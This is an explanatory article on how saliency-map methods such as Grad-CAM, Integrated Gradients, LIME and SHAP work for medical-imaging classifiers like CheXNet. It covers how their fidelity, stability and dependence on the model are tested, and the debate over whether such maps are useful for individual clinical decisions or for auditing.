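# Post-hoc explanations in medical imaging: fidelity, stability and dependence on the model

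## How saliency maps are computed and what is asked of them

A saliency map is a coloured overlay on an image, meant to show how much each part of the image contributed to a neural network's output. Radiology software lays such maps over X-rays, CT slices and mammograms, usually with red for the regions that contributed most. The colours represent attributions, which are numerical values for the contribution of each pixel or region. The map is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate procedure computes it after training and does not change the network's output. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, distinguish global explanations, which describe what a model associates with a disease across many images, from local ones, which concern a single image. Saliency maps are local explanations, meant to show why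 a particular patient's radiograph got its score.

### A network that scores a chest radiograph

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network on more than 100,000 frontal chest radiographs to score each one for pneumonia, and then extended it to 14 diseases. *Predicting intubation support requirement of patients using Chest X-ray* (2020) describes the preprocessing, in which software shrinks each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels and standardises its brightness. Suppose the network returns 0.88 for pneumonia. A radiologist cannot tell from that number alone whether it came from an opacity in the right lower lung, the outline of the heart or the lettering in the corner of the film. Suppose the software then overlays a red patch on the right lower lung. Whether the patch marks where the network found the pneumonia, as a reader would naturally assume, depends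 on how the software made it. Understanding that requires knowing a little about what happens inside the network.

CheXNet is a convolutional classifier. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The weights are learned in training. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows most of these steps, replacing negative values with zero and leaving positive values unchanged. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns, and the maps become smaller. In a network of CheXNet's design, the last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell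 corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the image, though pixels well outside that block also affect its value.

The network then averages each of the 1,024 maps to one number, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. The total is the logit, the raw score for pneumonia, written $S(x)$ for an image $x$. A fixed function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-S})$, converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88.

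The gradient is the derivative of the logit with respect to every pixel, so for a grey image of this size it is a list of 50,176 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the logit would rise if that pixel grew slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the logit to the pixels. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the unit's value was positive, and stops there if the ReLU had set the value to zero.

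### Maps made from the gradient

The oldest recipe displays the gradient itself:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)_i = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Take a toy "network" with two pixels and the logit $S = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, and an image in which $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 10$. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second, so the first looks thirty times as important. Yet the logit for this image is 1.3, and the second pixel supplied 1.0 of it. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value recovers those shares, and that is the method known as gradient times input:

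$$E_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}}(x)_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, the products add up exactly to the logit, apart from any constant term. For a deep network they generally do not, because the derivative describes the function only very close to the image, and the slope may be quite different a short distance away.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the trouble with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and $x$ is the only thing that could have produced it, but the slope there is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign $x$ an attribution of zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the slope along the whole way to the image instead of at its end. It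 needs a starting point, the baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there". The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies by the distance each pixel travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the true value. They recommend checking the total attribution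 against the difference in outputs and adding points if the two disagree.

The attributions depend on the choice of baseline, which for photographs is usually a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues also used black for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In the example they show, the attributions are concentrated on a few spots that look like lesions, and are positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it. On an X-ray, however, black can be a finding. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fracture that appears as black pixels. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for those pixels, so they receive no attribution however much the output depends on them.

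Guided Backpropagation leaves the formula for the gradient alone and changes the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it as a way to get cleaner pictures of what a unit deep in a network responds to. The change is one extra condition at every ReLU:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's value from the forward pass, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal passed back from the layer above, and each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation uses only the first condition. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that an earlier method, Deconvnet, uses only the second, and that Guided Backpropagation combines the two. Guided Backpropagation therefore discards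 all negative evidence at every layer. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. The resulting maps are sparse and sharp, with many pixels at exactly zero.

SmoothGrad is an add-on that works with any of these. Raw gradient maps tend to look like static, since the derivative can jump from pixel to pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed making $n$ copies of the image, adding fresh random noise to each, computing a map for every copy, and averaging:

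$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

$E$ can be the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. The user sets the noise level $\sigma$, usually at 10 to 20% of the difference between the image's brightest and darkest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021).

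### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes the method that radiologists meet most often, which works from the network's last convolutional layer rather than from the pixels. The researchers reasoned that this layer is the best one to use because its feature maps respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still record where in the image those patterns lie. The network next averages each map to a single number, which discards the positions.

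Grad-CAM runs backpropagation from the logit to that last layer only. For each feature map $A^k$ it takes the derivatives of the logit with respect to all $Z$ cells of the map and averages them into one weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the feature maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and cuts negative values to zero:

$$L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

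Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −1. A cell where the first map has the value 4 and the second has 1 gets $0.5 \times 4 - 1 \times 1 = 1$ and is highlighted. A cell with the values 1 and 2 gets −1.5, which the final step sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by saying that they want regions that support the class, and that negative cells probably belong to another class in the image. They also report that without it the maps sometimes covered more than the target object.

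The Grad-CAM output has the same resolution as the feature maps, which was 14 by 14 in the networks of the original paper. For a network like CheXNet it is 7 by 7, so 49 numbers cover the entire chest. Software enlarges this grid to the size of the radiograph by interpolation, which produces soft, rounded blobs whose edges carry no information about the border of a lesion. Multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, with the output of Guided Backpropagation gives finer detail. This combination is called Guided Grad-CAM.

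Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, an older technique that worked only for networks that average each of their last feature maps and feed the averages straight into the final score. CheXNet is one such network. In these networks, the derivatives are constant across each map, and the $\alpha_k$ are the final weights up to a common factor.

Vision transformers are a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them using computed "attention" weights. They have no convolutional feature maps of this sort, and a common overlay for them is attention rollout. It averages the attention weights within each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for the connections that carry each patch forward unchanged, and multiplies the matrices of all layers, which gives every patch a share in the final representation.

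### Maps made by masking: LIME and SHAP

All the methods described so far need access to the network's internal workings. The general-purpose forms of LIME and SHAP require only that the user can submit images and read the scores, so they also work on commercial software whose weights are secret. Both methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For one radiograph it goes as follows.

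1. A standard segmentation algorithm divides the image into $M$ superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels of similar brightness.
2. The program makes up a large number of masks at random. A mask is a string $z'$ of $M$ zeros and ones, where 1 leaves a superpixel as it is and 0 greys it out.
3. The network scores every masked image $z$. Call the score $f(z)$; in LIME it is normally the probability.
4. Each masked image gets a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original. Images with little hidden count for more.
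5. The program fits a linear function $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the scores by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$, and permits only a fixed number $K$ of superpixels to have a non-zero weight.

The weights $w$ are the attributions, and the display highlights the superpixels with large positive weights. The linear function is a surrogate model, meant to approximate the network around this one image. Ribeiro and colleagues call this aim local fidelity and note that if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. In their image example, they set $K$ to 10. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

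SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a question in game theory: if several players earn a sum together, how much of it is due to each? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the image regions as the players and the network's output as the sum. The difficulty is that a region's effect depends on which others are already visible. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B. With both hidden the network gives 0.1, with only A visible 0.4, with only B visible 0.2, and with both 0.9. Adding A raises the score by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes after B. The Shapley value takes the average over both orders, 0.5. For B the two increases are 0.1 and 0.5, and the average is 0.3. Together they make 0.8, which is precisely the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, for a set $F$ of $M$ regions,

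$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(T\cup\{i\}) - f(T)\big]$$

where $f(T)$ is the output when only the regions in $T$ are visible. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the regions of $T$ come before region $i$.

This formula is appealing because of a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider every method that writes the output as a base value plus one number per region, a class that includes LIME, and show that only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The base value and the numbers must add up to the actual output. A region that is missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a region adds at least as much as before to every combination of other regions, its number must not fall. The theorem assumes that the division into regions and the meaning of "hidden" are already fixed. Lundberg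 and Lee define the output with some regions hidden as the model's average output over all inputs that agree with this one on the visible regions. Nobody can compute that average exactly for radiographs, so practical versions treat the regions as independent or fill the hidden ones with average values. For images, the filling is often a fixed grey or a blur.

Nor can anyone compute the sum in full for more than a few regions. Fifty superpixels have $2^{50}$ subsets, about a thousand million million. One approximation draws random orders, reveals the regions one at a time, and averages the increases. Another, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but swaps LIME's distance-based weights for

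$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of visible regions. With these weights, and with no limit on the number of non-zero terms, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly if it has all the masks, and an estimate if it has a sample. For ten regions, a mask that leaves one region visible weighs 70 times as much as one that leaves five. The intuition is that a nearly empty or nearly full image isolates the effect of a single region best.

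Both approximations involve chance, as does LIME, so two runs on the same image can produce different maps. Two methods may also disagree when no chance is involved. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. The output is 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley calculation credits half to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Both sets of attributions add up correctly, but the methods define "contribution" differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

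The last step in every method is to turn the numbers into colours. Some programs discard the sign of an attribution and show only its size; others use two colours for evidence for and against. Nearly all rescale the map so that its largest value gets the strongest colour. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) also rescale their maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and they point out that it hides properties such as the sum of the attributions. Rescaling also gives a map a bright red spot even when no region changed the logit by much.

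### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Many papers call a saliency map "good" or "reliable" without reporting how this was assessed. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some kind of explanation, and only one of those formally measured its quality. Researchers who do measure quality use similar names for different properties. Boggust and colleagues consider "faithfulness" too broad to be a useful test, because a method can pass one common check for it and fail another. Four properties need to be distinguished.

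Dependence on the model is the most basic requirement for a saliency map. If someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, the network can no longer detect pneumonia, and a map that explains the network should change. A randomisation test checks whether it does. A variant of the test keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels of the training images. Dependence is necessary for an explanation but far from sufficient. For example, a method that coloured the pixels according to a checksum of the weights would produce a completely different map after every retraining, yet it would reveal nothing about any radiograph.

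Fidelity also requires that the model's output depend on the regions the map ranks as important. It describes how the map relates to the network, regardless of the patient's anatomy. Most fidelity tests alter those regions and measure how the model's confidence changes, as in deletion and insertion curves.

A saliency map is stable if it stays roughly the same when a small change to the image, such as noise too faint for a radiologist to notice or a shift of one pixel, leaves the prediction unchanged. Stability alone is easy to achieve. A program that painted the same red disc in the middle of every chest X-ray would be perfectly stable but would fail every test of dependence on the model.

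Finally, localisation compares the map with an expert's outline of the abnormality. It is the easiest of the four to judge by eye and the easiest to mistake for fidelity, because a radiologist who sees red on the lesion will naturally conclude that the network used the lesion. The overlap alone does not show that the network's output depends on it.

The part of an image that most affects a network's prediction may not be the part that shows the disease. In a hypothetical hospital, patients too ill to stand are all imaged with a portable X-ray machine that prints two letters in the upper corner of every film. A network trained on the hospital's archive learns to use the letters as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label but isn't a sign of the disease. For one patient with pneumonia in the right lower lung, the network gives a logit of 2.0, a probability of 0.88. Blanking out the letters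 lowers the logit to −1.5, a probability of 0.18. Covering the pneumonia instead lowers it only to 1.9, a probability of 0.87.

Suppose one explanation method colours the right lower lung red, inside the outline that the radiologist drew, perhaps because it favours dense patches with clear edges regardless of how the network uses them. Its localisation is excellent, but its fidelity is poor because the network's output hardly depends on that region. A second method colours the two letters red and leaves the lungs blank. This map has high fidelity, even though it fails completely on localisation. A busy reader would probably be reassured by the first map and dismiss the second as a malfunction, although only the second reveals the network's defect.

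The 2026 review makes the same distinction between "plausibility", meaning agreement with clinical expectation, and "faithfulness". The review considers plausible but unfaithful maps the more worrying kind, because a reader can't tell them from faithful ones by looking. Boggust and colleagues accept comparisons with human outlines as a test of a method only when the model is already known to rely on the outlined features.

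### Three measures that recur

Tests of dependence and stability compare the maps computed before and after a change to the weights or the image. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity for this comparison, two of which appear throughout the later literature.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, is borrowed from research on image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the two patches $a$ and $b$ in their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

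$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the score is the average over all windows. Identical maps score 1. A window that is blank in both maps also scores 1, so if two sparse maps are both blank in 90% of the windows, the total is about 0.9 even when the remaining windows contribute nothing.

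Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the attributions and compares only their order. It ranks the $n$ pixels of each map from most to least important, takes the difference $d_i$ between a pixel's two ranks, and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

(the formula for the case without ties). The result is 1 for the same order, near 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed one. If a second map of four regions swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth, every rank differs by 1 and $\rho$ is 0.6. The result can change greatly if the researcher drops the signs before ranking. If every attribution changes sign but keeps its size, the rank correlation is −1 with signs and 1 without them. Adebayo and colleagues therefore report both versions.

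The pointing game measures localisation. It counts a hit if the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside the marked lesion and a miss otherwise, and the score is hits divided by hits plus misses. Its main advantage is that it needs no threshold for which pixels count as highlighted. Because it uses only one pixel, a map that highlights one of two lesions scores the same as a map that highlights both. Selvaraju and colleagues modified the game for a similar reason, since the plain version measures only precision. Lesion size also affects the score, because a pixel picked at random would hit a lesion that fills 5% of the image one time in twenty.

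*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* quotes scores from a study of mammograms: 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.30 for its variant Grad-CAM++ and 0.35 for another variant, Eigen-CAM. These scores mean that the hottest pixel fell outside the marked lesion more often than inside it. The scores alone do not show whether the maps misrepresented the network or the network's output depended on tissue outside the lesion.

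## Three views of what saliency maps are good for

A saliency map can look plausible without being faithful to the model, and researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some want post-hoc maps kept out of decisions about individual patients. Others think that maps can be made faithful, and that the tests were at fault in several well-known failures. Still others think that an inexact map may be good enough for some uses, such as searching thousands of images for signs that a model relies on shortcuts. Some researchers hold parts of two of these views.

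### Against maps for individual decisions

Rudin (2018) makes the most uncompromising case against post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for any human to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and an explanation as a separate model meant to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. An explanation that reproduced all of that behaviour, she argues, would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and a doctor can't know whether it is wrong for her current patient.

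Even if a surrogate's outputs matched the original model's perfectly, it could still rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a score that doesn't. LIME and SHAP are less prone to this mistake because they hide image regions in many combinations, which breaks up the correlations between regions.

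The argument about 90% agreement also fits LIME's surrogate better than a gradient map, which makes no predictions to compare with the network's. A gradient map's weakness is that it conveys so little, which Rudin argues separately. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two essentially identical maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". A map can show which region a network uses without showing what the network does with it. On a chest X-ray, the maps for pneumonia and for a collapsed lung might both have a red patch over the right lower lung. Rudin complains that researchers seldom notice this problem because they usually display only the map for the correct class.

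Rudin proposes building models that need no separate explanation. For images, she favours a network with a prototype layer at its end. During training, this layer selects parts of the training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarities to get the score for the class. The user sees the matched parts and the weighted similarities that make up the score. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. However, her examples are birds, and the similarities still depend on the earlier layers. A radiologist would learn that the network had matched a patch of lung to a patch from an earlier case of pneumonia, but not which property made them similar.

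Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that a finite dataset often allows many different models with close to the best possible accuracy. The larger this collection, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can understand. This gives a reason to look for such a model but doesn't prove that one will be found. She is more confident about tables of meaningful measurements than about images, where she grants that deep learning has brought major gains. She also suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

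Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's distrust of the maps but want a different remedy. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out the position they took in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. One objection concerns what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map shows which area was important but not which of its features were important. The clinician has to infer that, and will probably settle on whatever she would have noticed there herself. If she sees an opacity under the red patch, she assumes that the network responded to the opacity. According to an MIT News summary of a report in *Fortune*, Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that current techniques can describe in broad terms how a system works, but consider the techniques' explanations of individual decisions unreliable.

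Ghassemi and colleagues instead want rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately affected. The precedent is that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that they work.

Each side cites evidence that challenges the other's position. Rudin describes a real pneumonia network that picked up the word "portable" on X-rays, and she warns that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new equipment. A trial at the old hospital would not have revealed either problem. Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when the model displayed its weighting formula than when it displayed nothing. If the result holds for radiologists, it counts against interpretable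 models as well as saliency maps. In the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*, she argues that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population in its training data.

Holm thinks that validation alone is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. If a validated system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. This is a good reason to want an explanation, but it is not evidence that a saliency map provides one. Holm claims only that post-hoc methods might in principle provide such explanations.

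More recent papers state this view no less strongly. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, a 2025 article on medical imaging, argues that the methods create false confidence and that an attacker can manipulate explanations to look reasonable beside a wrong prediction. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a reader can deduce nothing tangible from a local explanation unless the developer also asserts that the model's decision function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. For instance, a gradient can't be used to predict the model's output for a slightly different image unless there is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

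Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind CheXNet, is more cautious. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, he describes saliency maps as "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", and his team wants them refined before hospitals adopt them widely. Rudin would reject the implication that they could become reliable enough.

### Better maps and better tests

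Refining the maps requires a way to tell better maps from worse ones. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that researchers have been discarding methods because of a randomisation test that cannot justify doing so. They accept that a good map should depend on the model's learned weights, but they dispute that failing the test proves a method's maps do not depend on those weights.

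Binder and colleagues criticise the version of the test that randomises the network's layers from the output back towards the image. A method passes if its maps from before and after randomisation have low similarity, often measured by SSIM. But two maps of pure noise are also dissimilar, so a method can score better by producing noisier maps. Faithful maps should also resemble each other to some extent, because the layers nearest the image keep their trained weights until the randomisation reaches them. If those layers do not respond to the empty background of a film, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the background blank both times. Binder and colleagues also point out that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the randomisation test, beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

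Binder and colleagues treat "good explanation" as several separate properties, including robustness, localisation and faithfulness to the output, each with its own tests. They warn against selecting or dismissing a method on the basis of any one test, but this doesn't amount to a claim that today's maps are sound. In practice, a hospital would take a set of measurements on its own network, since the same method may do well on one network and badly on another.

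Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that metrics for judging explanations are hard to validate because researchers seldom know the true explanation of a network's output. She cites Hedström and colleagues among those who have found proposed metrics unreliable. Artificial datasets can be built so that the right answer is known, but a method that does well on them will not necessarily do well on real images. Chaszczewicz agrees with Binder and colleagues that a failed randomisation test does not show a method to be insensitive to the weights in general, but she is more pessimistic, concluding that no existing method is dependable regardless of the task. Even a perfect metric would not show whether people draw the right conclusions from a map. That is presumably why Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in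 Medical Image Analysis*, ask for explanations that are clinically useful as well as technically sound.

### Judging a map by its job

In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) focus on the task of a clinician who has to accept or overrule a model's output. They concede that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, but argue that this doesn't make them worthless. Human experts also often explain their judgements in ways that don't match the mental process behind them, and other people rely on those explanations anyway. Many scientific models are literally false and still help people to understand things.

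Holm also compares explanations to the ideal gas law, but adds that they would have to meet the standards of validated scientific models. That condition is demanding, because physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law breaks down, while a doctor looking at a Grad-CAM overlay on a particular radiograph has no similar guide to when the overlay is unreliable.

Hatherley and colleagues respond with evidence about how people perform with the maps. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, teams of radiologists and AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than without them, and the radiologists were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would respond to a change in the input. Hatherley and colleagues also report studies with opposite results, including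 some in which explanations made the combined performance of people and AI worse. Empty explanations, which give no information about the model, can raise trust about as much as genuine ones, so researchers have to count correct and incorrect decisions to judge whether a map is useful. Hatherley and colleagues suggest reducing over-reliance by requiring doctors to record their own judgement, or to wait thirty seconds, before the software displays its recommendation.

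Auditing is different because no patient's treatment depends on a single map. Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machine prints two letters on every film, and an engineer who makes maps for 1,000 films finds red over the letters on 600 of them. None of those maps needs to be exact, because she can blank out the letters, run the network again and see whether the scores fall.

Opponents of using saliency maps in patient care accept much of this. Ghassemi holds that explanations can and should help to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the University of Toronto article. Rudin writes that even an explainable model, not only an interpretable one, would have revealed the fault in the network that picked up the word "portable". *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that organisations often used explanations only internally,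 for troubleshooting.

Averaging over many films, however, reduces only the random errors in the maps, not the systematic ones. If a method favours sharp edges, it will mark the letters whether or not the network uses them. The engineer would discover that mistake when she blanked out the letters. A method that never marks the letters, even when the network uses them, is worse for her because it gives her no reason to test them.

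*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* goes further and questions whether local explanations in their current form are suitable for auditing, particularly under the European Union's AI Act. This objection is strongest for an outside auditor who receives only the maps. An engineer who can rerun the model can get information that the maps don't provide.

### Where the views part

Four questions divide these positions, and each is open to experiment, at least in part.

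Nearly everyone accepts that an explanation has to depend on what the network learned, but people disagree about how much a saliency map should change, and after which alterations to the weights. Randomising only the last layer, for example, leaves most of the network unchanged.

Binder and colleagues test fidelity by covering parts of an image and recording how the output changes, though they acknowledge that the altered images are implausible inputs. Rudin argues that even if maps scored well on average, a doctor still couldn't tell whether the map for her own patient was unfaithful to the model.

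Instability in a saliency map may come from the model, although *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* lists it as a defect of the explanation methods. A network's output may respond very differently to two images that a radiologist could not tell apart, even if both get the same prediction. A faithful map would then have to change too, and a steady one would conceal the problem. Binder and colleagues note that gradients in networks with ReLUs behave much like noise, even though software computes them exactly. Smoothing the gradients makes the map look less noisy but does not make the network any less erratic.

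Most of these researchers would say that a saliency map of uncertain fidelity can still be useful to an engineer, who can check every suspicion against the model. They disagree about whether it helps a doctor, who has one patient and usually cannot rerun the network with part of the image removed. Hatherley and colleagues think that she can still decide better with the map than without it, while Ghassemi and colleagues expect her to read her own opinion into it.

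## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

Software can compute a saliency map for any network, including one that has learned nothing. In their randomisation tests, Adebayo and colleagues therefore compare a trained network's maps with maps from the same network after replacing its weights with random numbers or retraining it on shuffled labels. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like.

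### Overwriting the weights

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of animals and everyday objects. The correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 93.9% of the test photographs. The other two networks were small. One had two convolutional layers, and the other was a multilayer perceptron, an older design without filters in which every pixel connects to every unit of the first layer. Adebayo and colleagues trained both on handwritten digits from MNIST and small pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST. They also tested Inception v4, a later version of Inception, which was trained on children's bone X-rays.

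Cascading randomisation starts at the output and works downwards:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with small random numbers from a bell curve around zero.
3. Compute the map again and compare it with the original.
4. Replace the weights of the next layer down as well, compute another map, and continue until no learned weights remain.

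Inception v3 groups its layers into blocks, and the procedure took 17 rounds. The first round randomized the output layer, which turns the features found by the rest of the network into class scores. This made the network's answers arbitrary but left the filters for edges and textures intact. A map that explains the answer should change after this round, though Binder and colleagues point out that it may not change completely.

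A second version of the test randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others. It can therefore measure the effect of the fifth layer alone, which the cascade can't do because it has already randomised four other layers by then.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps on four measures: rank correlation with the signs of the attributions, rank correlation without them, SSIM, and similarity of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). They used the last two only for the ImageNet photographs, because both suit natural images. HOG summarises the directions of the edges in each 16-by-16-pixel cell of a map, and the score is the correlation between the two maps' summaries. Adebayo and colleagues also compared gradient maps with random noise for 50 images. The similarity was below 0.002 on every measure, so a high score does indicate a real resemblance.

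The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as more layers were randomised. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomised. Randomising one layer at a time produced the same pattern, and the maps from these last two methods stayed almost unchanged whichever layer was randomised.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of both methods identical even when the early layers were randomized. In their own runs on VGG-16, another standard classifier of photographs, the Guided Backpropagation maps still stayed the same when they randomized the last layer. These maps are therefore insensitive to the later layers, but the stronger claim that they ignore the whole network does not hold.

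Similarity measures disagreed about Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. In one example, a photograph of a small bird called a junco, the bird's shape was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of the absolute values all reflected this resemblance. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps had lost the information about which pixels counted for or against the class.

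Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends partly on the measure. Its maps for Inception v3 scored near the top of the SSIM scale, as did those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM as passing. Its score may be high because Grad-CAM maps are often blank over much of the image, which inflates SSIM.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

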